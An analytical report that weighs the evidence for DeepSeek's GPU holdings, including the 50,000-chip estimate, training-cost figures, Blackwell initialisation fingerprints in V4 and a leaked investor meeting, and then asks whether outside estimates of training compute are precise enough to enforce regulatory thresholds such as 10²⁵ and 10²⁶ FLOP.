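DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, and the two companies share computers. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview by 暗涌Waves with their founder, Liang Wenfeng, reports that High-Flyer's first AI cluster had 1,100 GPUs and that its second cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by the engineers who built the second cluster, gives the same count. High-Flyer bought these chips in 2021, before the US restricted them, and there has been little dispute about them.

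In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek didn't say how many other chips it had.

ChinaTalk had already published a much larger number in November 2024. Its article *Deepseek* gave the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as upwards of 50,000 Hopper GPUs. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of American export controls. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 January, estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 Hoppers of several types and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

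In April 2025 the US House committee on competition with China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted chips. In June an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. That reply is about the chips DeepSeek used, so it could be accurate for V3 even if the company also had H100s elsewhere.

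### Converting 50,000 Hoppers

Patel and colleagues warned readers that 50,000 Hoppers were "not the same as 50,000 H100", because the Hopper generation also includes the H800 and the much slower H20. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They gave no number for the H20, but if it made up the rest of the fleet there were 30,000 of them. At the conversion rates used earlier for China's legal imports, the fleet comes to:

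10,000 × 1.00 + 10,000 × 1.00 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents

Wang's version of the claim is therefore about twice as large as SemiAnalysis's, although both contain the number 50,000.

| Chips counted | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H800s used to train V3 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| The same H800s and High-Flyer's A100s | About 12,000 | 5,200 |
| SemiAnalysis's Hopper fleet | About 50,000 | 24,500 |
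| SemiAnalysis's fleet and the A100s | About 60,000 | 27,700 |
| Wang's H100s | About 50,000 | 50,000 |

DeepSeek's own papers cover only the first two rows. The A100s probably performed below their rating because High-Flyer bought the cheaper plug-in-card version. The cluster's engineers reported that their design reached 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 servers.

The estimate of 24,500 H100-equivalents depends heavily on the mix of chips. If 5,000 of the supposed H20s were really H100s, the total would rise by 17 percent. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek already had all of the H20s. Patel and colleagues wrote that the company had "orders for many more", which could be in addition to the 50,000 chips or included in them. Without any H20s, the fleet would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

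The 50,000 figure is less misleading as a measure of capacity to serve users, because the H20's fast memory matters more for that work. SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek benefited from this memory when running its models, so someone estimating how many customers it could serve might reasonably count an H20 as a full H100.

The legal dispute is about the 10,000 H100s, which make up a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's fleet but about 41 percent of the fleet's computing speed. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s and H20s legally. Their numbers are plausible, since 10,000 H800s would be about 9 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of legal sales, and 30,000 H20s would be about 3 percent of the H20s Nvidia probably sold to China in the year to January 2025. SemiAnalysis mainly attributed the fleet's size to delays in American export controls. Those delays explain the H800s well, but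 they are a poor explanation for the H100s unless some of those were outside China. SemiAnalysis did say that the fleet was spread over several locations.

### Where the 50,000 came from

Two of the three early sources for the 50,000 GPU figure come from the same person. Patel was the source for ChinaTalk's article and the first-named author of SemiAnalysis's. The first article said "upwards of" 50,000 and the second said "around" 50,000, which turned a guess at the minimum into a central estimate.

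Wang didn't say where the figure came from. He may have heard it from someone who knew, since Scale AI sold data to many AI developers. But Patel's guess had been public for about two months, and anyone who took "Hopper" to mean "H100" would have arrived at exactly Wang's claim. That seems the most likely explanation, though it is unproven.

Press coverage then made the estimate seem better established without adding evidence. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called SemiAnalysis's estimate a "finding" that undermined the idea of cheap training. It also misattributed V3's $6 million and 2,048 GPUs to R1. The House committee's use of "reportedly" suggests that it also relied on published claims, and the official who spoke to Reuters gave no count.

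DeepSeek's job advertisements offered researchers unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. The advertisements are only weak evidence for a fleet of 50,000, because recruiters exaggerate and DeepSeek's A100s and the H800s used to train V3 already come to about 12,000.

No second source for the figure has been shown. SemiAnalysis follows the chip industry closely and may well have had good sources, as it probably did for GPT-4. But the free part of its article gives no purchase records, whereas the GPT-4 leak included parameter and token counts that outsiders could multiply to estimate training compute. The evidence best supports the view that in January 2025 DeepSeek and High-Flyer had more than the 5,200 H100-equivalents they had documented, and that 24,500 is one well-connected analyst's guess. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s has no visible support.

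### Rent and purchase price

DeepSeek's $5.576 million and SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion differ by a factor of 287, and many readers took this as a sign that DeepSeek had lied. The factor has two parts. The supposed fleet has 24 times as many chips as the V3 run. And buying a chip costs about 12 times as much as renting one for the length of the run, which lasted 57 days:

$1.6 billion ÷ 50,000 chips = $32,000 per chip

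1,361 hours × $2 per hour ≈ $2,700 per chip

Multiplied together, the two parts account for the whole difference. None of it requires either figure to be false.

SemiAnalysis's cost figures suggest that the rental price of $2 an hour is reasonable. Besides the servers, it listed $944 million for operating the clusters. If that sum covers four years, the average chip costs about $51,000 to own and run over that period, or $1.45 an hour. An H800 would cost more than this average, which includes many cheaper H20s.

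Outsiders can also check DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours against general formulas. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses such formulas to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10 percent less than DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost of $2.9 million is half of DeepSeek's figure because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the product. The headlines deserve this criticism more than DeepSeek does, because its technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues also described the figure as the cost of pretraining alone, but it includes V3's short later training stages.

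DeepSeek's engineers did encourage the confusion. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas DeepSeek had trained V3 on "just 2,048" H800s. This compares the chips used for a single training run with all the chips in other companies' clusters. The V3 technical report also refers to "our cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs", which a hurried reader could take to mean that DeepSeek had no others.

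SemiAnalysis probably calculated its $1.6 billion cost from the number of chips, so the cost isn't separate evidence for the 50,000 chips. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same article, also gives 50,000 GPUs but puts the cost of the servers at $1.3 billion, which suggests that SemiAnalysis revised the cost by changing its assumptions about prices.

The number of chips needed to develop V3 can be estimated roughly from its final training run. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If the share was the same at DeepSeek and V3 was its only major model that year, its research used about 28 million chip-hours, or around 3,200 H800s running all year. DeepSeek would have needed more chips for other models and for its users, and High-Flyer would have needed some for trading. A fleet of only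 2,048 chips is therefore hard to believe, but a company with far fewer than 50,000 could have developed V3.

### The cost of R1

The first paper on R1 gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek omitted the figure because it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than people thought.

In September 2025, DeepSeek supplied a cost of $294,000 in a version of the paper published in *Nature*. This is about 5 percent of the cost of V3 and, at $2 an hour, pays for 147,000 chip-hours. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have done that work in three days, and 50,000 similar chips could have done it in about three hours.

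If the figure is right, SemiAnalysis's argument from silence was wrong, because training R1 didn't require a large hidden fleet. But DeepSeek chose what to include in the figure, and failed attempts and experiments may have used much more compute. The disclosure doesn't show how many chips the company owned, since any of the fleets in the table could easily supply 147,000 chip-hours. It also can't be used to judge the claims about H100s, because a company can train one model on legally bought chips and keep restricted ones for other work.

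### Blackwell fingerprints in V4

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. American officials and journalists had already alleged that the company was using restricted Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence. The first such evidence appeared in November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) identifies DePue as a former OpenAI employee.

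DePue's method uses the published weights. A developer starts a model by filling it with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the number of processor cores in the chip that generates them. Faint traces of these starting values survive training. DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seeds and layouts for ones that reproduce them.

Both V4 models match Blackwell chips. The smaller one, V4-Flash, matches those with 148 cores (the B200 or B300), and V4-Pro matches those with 152 (the GB200 or GB300). DePue confirmed the Flash result on a real Blackwell chip. The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the weakest test DePue reports is 20 standard deviations above random variation, while a search of this size should produce a chance match of only about eight. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers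 had named their hardware.

This largely confirms that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. The simplest explanation is that it also trained V4 on them, but the evidence doesn't confirm this, because a developer could create the starting weights on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs notes that the fingerprints don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. They may have been in a data centre outside China, which is a common arrangement. Smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

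The fingerprints of DeepSeek's models up to V3 match Hopper chips, but they cannot settle the older dispute over H100s because the H800, the H200 and the server version of the H100 all leave the same pattern. They therefore neither support nor undermine Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek used H800s.

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each run needed, by dividing the training compute by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35 percent utilisation:

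| Model | Assumed length of run | Best estimate of Blackwell GPUs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Six to eight weeks | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| V4-Pro | Two to three months | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |

The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match is limited evidence for the method, because DePue already knew that figure and DeepSeek had published how long the run took. The length of the V4 run is a guess. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in one month, it needed two or three times as many chips.

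It makes sense to add the two estimates because the models match different chips, so DeepSeek could not have used the same machines for both. If it trained each model on the type of chip that produced its starting weights, it had access to about 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 7,600 to 10,100 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the chips DeepSeek had documented by the end of 2024. It is a minimum for the chips DeepSeek could use, including any it rented.

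### The leaked investor meeting

The most direct statement about DeepSeek's hardware since then came from Liang, if it is genuine. In July 2026, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting with investors, held that May, spread on Chinese social media. Feng's (2026) *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* reported that DeepSeek didn't confirm its authenticity. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported that the news service Yicai had also seen minutes of a recent investor meeting, though this may have been the same document. Liang's reaction is better evidence that the transcript is genuine. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he was said to be so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round.

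Liang told the investors that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it had sold to bigger Chinese internet companies. He said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

If the transcript is accurate, it is strong evidence that DeepSeek obtained chips in breach of American rules. Liang was in a position to know, and the admission risked trouble for the company. However, he was also trying to reassure investors who kept asking about training on Chinese hardware, which gave him a reason to make DeepSeek's supply sound secure. The remark is consistent with the traces of Blackwell chips and hard to reconcile with Nvidia's repeated statements that it had seen no evidence of diverted chips. It supports the officials' general allegation, but Liang said only "some" and didn't name a model, so it neither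 supports nor undermines the figure of 50,000.

The 16,000 chips that Huawei has allocated to DeepSeek shouldn't be added to DeepSeek's stock until Huawei delivers them. According to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend chips, which shouldn't be counted yet either. Even if each chip needed 3 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt would power more than 300,000 of them, about 20 times Huawei's allocation.

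DeepSeek's finances are an equally poor guide to its GPU holdings. It raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That would buy nearly 230,000 Blackwell GPUs at Unemployment Labs' price of about $70,000 each. But Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, says in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on. Analysts can estimate OpenAI's chips from its spending because OpenAI can rent as much computing power as it is willing to pay for, within the limits of supply. This method doesn't work for a Chinese developer because export controls limit how much computing power its money can get.

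### Evidence that would settle the total

An inventory would settle the dispute if it listed how many of each type of chip there were on a stated date, where they were, and which belonged to DeepSeek, which to High-Flyer, and which were rented. The date matters because the 50,000 figure is for January 2025, and the Blackwell chips used for V4 probably came later. Even a count far above 50,000 today might not show that Patel was right about January 2025.

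Analysts could use satellite images to test the estimate if they could identify the buildings. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At the wattages SpaceX reported for its H100s, 20,000 H100s and H800s would draw about 42 megawatts with cooling, as much as one building on Huawei's Horinger campus. But chips spread over several sites, or mixed with other tenants' machines, would be much harder to recognise.

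Court records could show that particular restricted chips reached DeepSeek, if prosecutors named it as the buyer. Matching the serial numbers on DeepSeek's servers against Nvidia's shipping records would be better, because it would also show who first bought the chips.

DeepSeek may eventually have to publish audited accounts if it sells shares to the public, a plan it has postponed. A prospectus would probably give the value of its computers and its rental commitments, with legal penalties for false statements. The prospectus might still omit the chips in dispute, because High-Flyer's hardware would appear in another company's accounts and DeepSeek would have a strong incentive not to itemise any chips it had obtained in breach of American rules.

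## Whether the errors are small enough for compute thresholds

A compute threshold requires a yes-or-no answer about each model. If an estimate is close to the threshold, an error that would hardly matter in a chart of industry trends can decide whether a law applies.

### The limits

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a now-defunct Biden administration executive order. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the US AI Diffusion Framework also used 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "controlled models".

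Developers can legally cross these thresholds, but they take on duties when they do. A treaty could instead ban runs above a certain size. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would limit both training runs and chip clusters.

Under the AI Act, developers calculate their own compute, so outsiders' estimates matter mainly when a developer reports no figure or when someone doubts the figure it reports.

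### What one estimate can establish

Epoch AI's grades for training compute stand for 90 percent intervals of about a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distance between an estimate and a threshold, in standard deviations, is:

z = 1.645 × log₁₀(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ log₁₀(interval factor)

For an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁶ and an interval factor of 3, z is about 1.04. About 15 percent of a bell curve lies further above its centre than that, so the model has a 15 percent chance of being over the threshold. The same calculation gives these chances for other estimates:

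| Estimate (FLOP) | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 10²⁷ | Over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

To be 95 percent sure that a model is under the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, an analyst needs an estimate that is lower by the full factor for its grade. The estimate can be at most 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the best grade, 10²⁵ for the middle one and 3.2 × 10²⁴ for the worst, Speculative. The Speculative limit is below even the EU's threshold, so an analyst can use a Speculative estimate to rule out that a model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP only if the model is small by current standards.

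### The effect of bias

These percentages hold only if estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute were biased upwards.

Suppose a regulator flags every model with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how often it would wrongly flag a run that really took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and how often it would miss one that took 2 × 10²⁶:

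| Interval factor | Typical estimate | Smaller run wrongly flagged | Larger run missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | Twice the true value | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | Half the true value | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | Correct | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | Twice the true value | 50% | 16% |
| 10 | Half the true value | 16% | 50% |

If estimates are biased upward, a regulator catches more of the models that are over the limit but also wrongly flags many that are under it. It wrongly flags even more if most models are under the limit. With 20 runs of the smaller size, five of the larger size, an interval factor of 3 and estimates that are typically twice the true value, the regulator would flag about ten models wrongly and five correctly.

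With an interval factor of 3, Vladimir Nesov's original informal guess of the Opus 4 models' training compute would have made it 95 percent likely that they were over California's threshold, but Nesov now thinks several were under it.

The bias in the estimates probably differs between developers and methods, so halving every estimate to remove a twofold bias could make some of them less accurate. For example, Epoch AI seems to have underestimated GPT-4.5's training compute. Halving an estimate that was already too low would make a regulator more likely to miss a large training run.

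### Models that Epoch AI can't place

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. For some of the 22, the range around the estimate included 10²⁵. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate, but suspected from the model's ranking and the developer's resources that the model might have reached the threshold. The 22 include the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

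Many of the 33 models are uncertain too. Eight have no compute figure, and 13 of the other 25 have figures below 3 × 10²⁵. The list uses different names for its grades. If "High-precision" means accurate to within a factor of 3, "Low-precision" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31, only Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-2 and Grok-3 are at least 95 percent likely to be above the threshold, and Grok-2 only just. About six of the 25 would be expected to be below it.

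Six may be too many, because when Epoch AI tested the method of estimating compute from test scores, its errors were mostly within a factor of 5 rather than 10. That accuracy would be enough to place GPT-4.5 above the threshold too, though errors could be larger for secretive developers.

Even a developer's own figure can leave it unclear whether a model reached a threshold. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and if it rounded to two significant figures, the true total could have been slightly below the 10²⁵ threshold.

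Some of the 22 models that Epoch AI left out are probably above the threshold, which would partly offset the errors among the 33. The list is therefore more reliable for estimating roughly how many models the EU's rule covers than for determining whether it covers a particular model.

### Forecasts of how many models would qualify

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would exceed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning started from about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI predicted about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80.

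Nobody can yet score these forecasts properly, because most developers haven't disclosed the compute of their 2026 models. Disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about Claude and GPT-5 suggest that Epoch AI's central forecast was too high. A long series of Claude releases might also add only one or two models to the total, because Epoch AI counts models that share a pretraining run as one.

Epoch AI's central forecast assumed that compute for the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, which it put at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's next big pretraining run is about a fifth of that. He is an outsider guessing about a single company, but his figure fits the lower scenario better than the central forecast.

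The forecasts also led to policy advice that now looks doubtful. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Kumar and Manning considered thresholds that would rise automatically because they were defined relative to the largest training run so far. By the end of 2026, Anthropic was arguing that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was too high and already missed important models.

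### Chip stocks and single runs

Limits on training are harder to check by counting chips, because a single run uses only a small share of them. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. To finish in that time, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2,900.

The table divides the width of some published ranges by 29,000:

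| Chip stock | Published range (H100-equivalents) | Width | Simultaneous 10²⁶ FLOP runs within the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 550,000–700,000 | 150,000 | 5 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.25–2.19 million | 940,000 | 32 |
| Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.31 million | 45 |
| All AI computing available to China | 1.8–4.8 million | 3.0 million | 103 |

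The numbers in the last column would be ten times higher for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Five runs over California's threshold could go unnoticed within even SpaceXAI's unusually narrow range. To notice 29,000 missing chips by subtracting one total from another, an analyst would have to know OpenAI's stock to within about 2 percent and the world's to within about 0.15 percent.

These widths mean that a country could declare a total near the bottom of the published range, keep enough undeclared chips for dozens of large training runs, and still appear consistent with the best outside evidence. The widths aren't estimates of secret training, because most of the chips serve users or run experiments and are spread over many sites.

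How useful an estimate of a single company's chip stock is depends on which compute threshold applies. At 40 percent utilisation, the 5,200 H100-equivalents that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had documented could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 56 days, so there would be reason to ask DeepSeek about the EU's threshold even without the disputed chips. The disputed chips matter a great deal for California's threshold, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a year and a half on the documented chips but about four months on the 24,500 H100-equivalents implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

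### Covert training

Anthropic's disclosure also worried people who want international limits on AI. Plan A, one proposal for such limits, would make improvements in training methods public. According to the commenter backslashN, Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the improvements. If a leading model can be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Another commenter in the same thread, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

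Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. A model as strong as Fable 5.2 would take more. These figures are guesses, since Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of any Fable model.

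The size of the run makes a large practical difference to how visible it is. These figures use the 2.1 kilowatts that each H100 needs from a site's power supply, including cooling:

| Run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Site power | H100s for a year | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 88,000 | 184 MW | 24,000 | 50 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 61 MW | 8,000 | 17 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 6 MW | 800 | 2 MW |

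Satellite analysts have a reasonable chance of noticing a new 184-megawatt AI site, which would be larger than Huawei's Horinger campus by Epoch AI's estimate. They have almost no chance of detecting 6 megawatts of AI computing inside an ordinary data centre. A developer could also make a run harder to detect by slowing it down, since 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year needs only 17 megawatts. The chips for a smaller run would also be fairly easy to get. A broker in Malaysia sent 2,400 H100s to China in one order, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months.

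Nesov's reply is convincing for the strongest models of late 2026, but it may not hold for long. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold annual improvement for developers matching what others have already achieved, which would shorten that to less than seven months. A critic replied that this result depends on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. CNAS projected that the cost of training to any given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware.

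A covert developer would fall behind if the leading laboratories kept their better methods secret, but Plan A would require the laboratories to publish them. The case for publishing was much stronger when people thought only very large clusters could use the results.

### Asking questions and proving a breach

Supporters of compute thresholds don't usually expect an estimate alone to decide how a model is regulated. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use a threshold as an "initial filter" to identify which models to examine. Closer study, such as testing the model's capabilities, would then determine what safety measures the developer must take. They would also let some precautions apply automatically at the threshold, provided the regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

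Outside estimates are good enough for deciding which developers to ask about their training compute. If a model has a 31 percent chance of being over the limit, a regulator can reasonably ask the developer for its total. A mistaken question creates some paperwork for the developer, whereas a missed model could go without any safety checks. An upward bias in the estimates is therefore tolerable, and a regulator that wanted to miss few models might even prefer one.

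A finding that a developer broke the law needs much better evidence, particularly if the penalty is large. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic to tie fines to a company's global revenue. An estimate with a 15 percent chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold would be a poor basis for such a fine.

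Developers keep training logs that contain the missing evidence, but outsiders don't have them. Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies could also verify how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. An outside estimate is most useful when it gives a regulator grounds to ask for those records.

Estimates can support a stronger conclusion when a run far exceeds the threshold. Even with an interval factor of 31, an estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP implies a 95 percent chance that the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run would need about 900,000 H100s for 100 days, so it would probably leave physical evidence as well.

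This advantage disappears if the limit is low. Under a treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a run 31 times over the limit would need only about 9,000 H100s for 100 days, drawing around 19 megawatts. Outsiders become less reliable at noticing even gross violations as the limit gets stricter, which increases the need for inspectors with access to the sites.

### Lowering the threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, IT之家 reported. Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and that it had, for example, left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

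A lower threshold would make leading models easier to classify. If a model's estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with an interval factor of 10, it has a 31 percent chance of exceeding 10²⁶ but an 87 percent chance of exceeding 10²⁵. The doubtful cases would then mostly be smaller models, like the 22 that Epoch AI couldn't rule out. There are more of these models, and their developers may have fewer staff to answer a regulator's questions.

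David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In October he wrote that a draft bill circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In his view, the extra costs would give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals.

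Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undermined the comparison, at least for Claude. Most of the company's 2026 models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks may still be right about the very largest models, including those of other companies, whose compute remains secret.

The forecasts partly support the concern about smaller companies, since Kumar and Manning expected at least 103 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. But a run of that size now costs about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which few start-ups would spend on a single model. A rule limited to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would also exempt most start-ups.

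### Measuring capability or company size instead

Some critics would rely less on training compute. In their joint article, Epoch AI and the writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter warn that developers could soon train models that stay far below a threshold but exceed the capabilities it was meant to catch. They argue that updating thresholds periodically could deal with steady progress in pretraining, but probably not with new kinds of training whose effects are poorly understood. They suggest adding capability tests, or regulating particular uses of AI or whole organisations. They also say compute has practical advantages, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the total afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies.

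Outsiders can measure capability more easily than compute in one respect, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. But they can't test models that a company uses only internally, and testing a released model comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run.

Limits based on pretraining loss would be even harder for outsiders to check. Kaplan describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal that laboratories adopt "common limits", based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. To verify such a promise, an outsider would need the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release, and the text the company used to test it.

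Outside estimates work best for thresholds based on company size. If a law applied to any developer with more than 500,000 H100-equivalents, all five developers that Epoch AI tracks would have been above the threshold at the end of 2025, even at the bottom of their estimated ranges. With a threshold of 1 million, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be above it, SpaceXAI would be below it, and only Anthropic and Meta would be uncertain. Revenue would be even easier to check for companies that publish audited accounts.

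A rule that covered only large developers would miss a small one that trained a dangerous model efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator that watched only those companies would be unlikely to find a covert run on the remaining chips.
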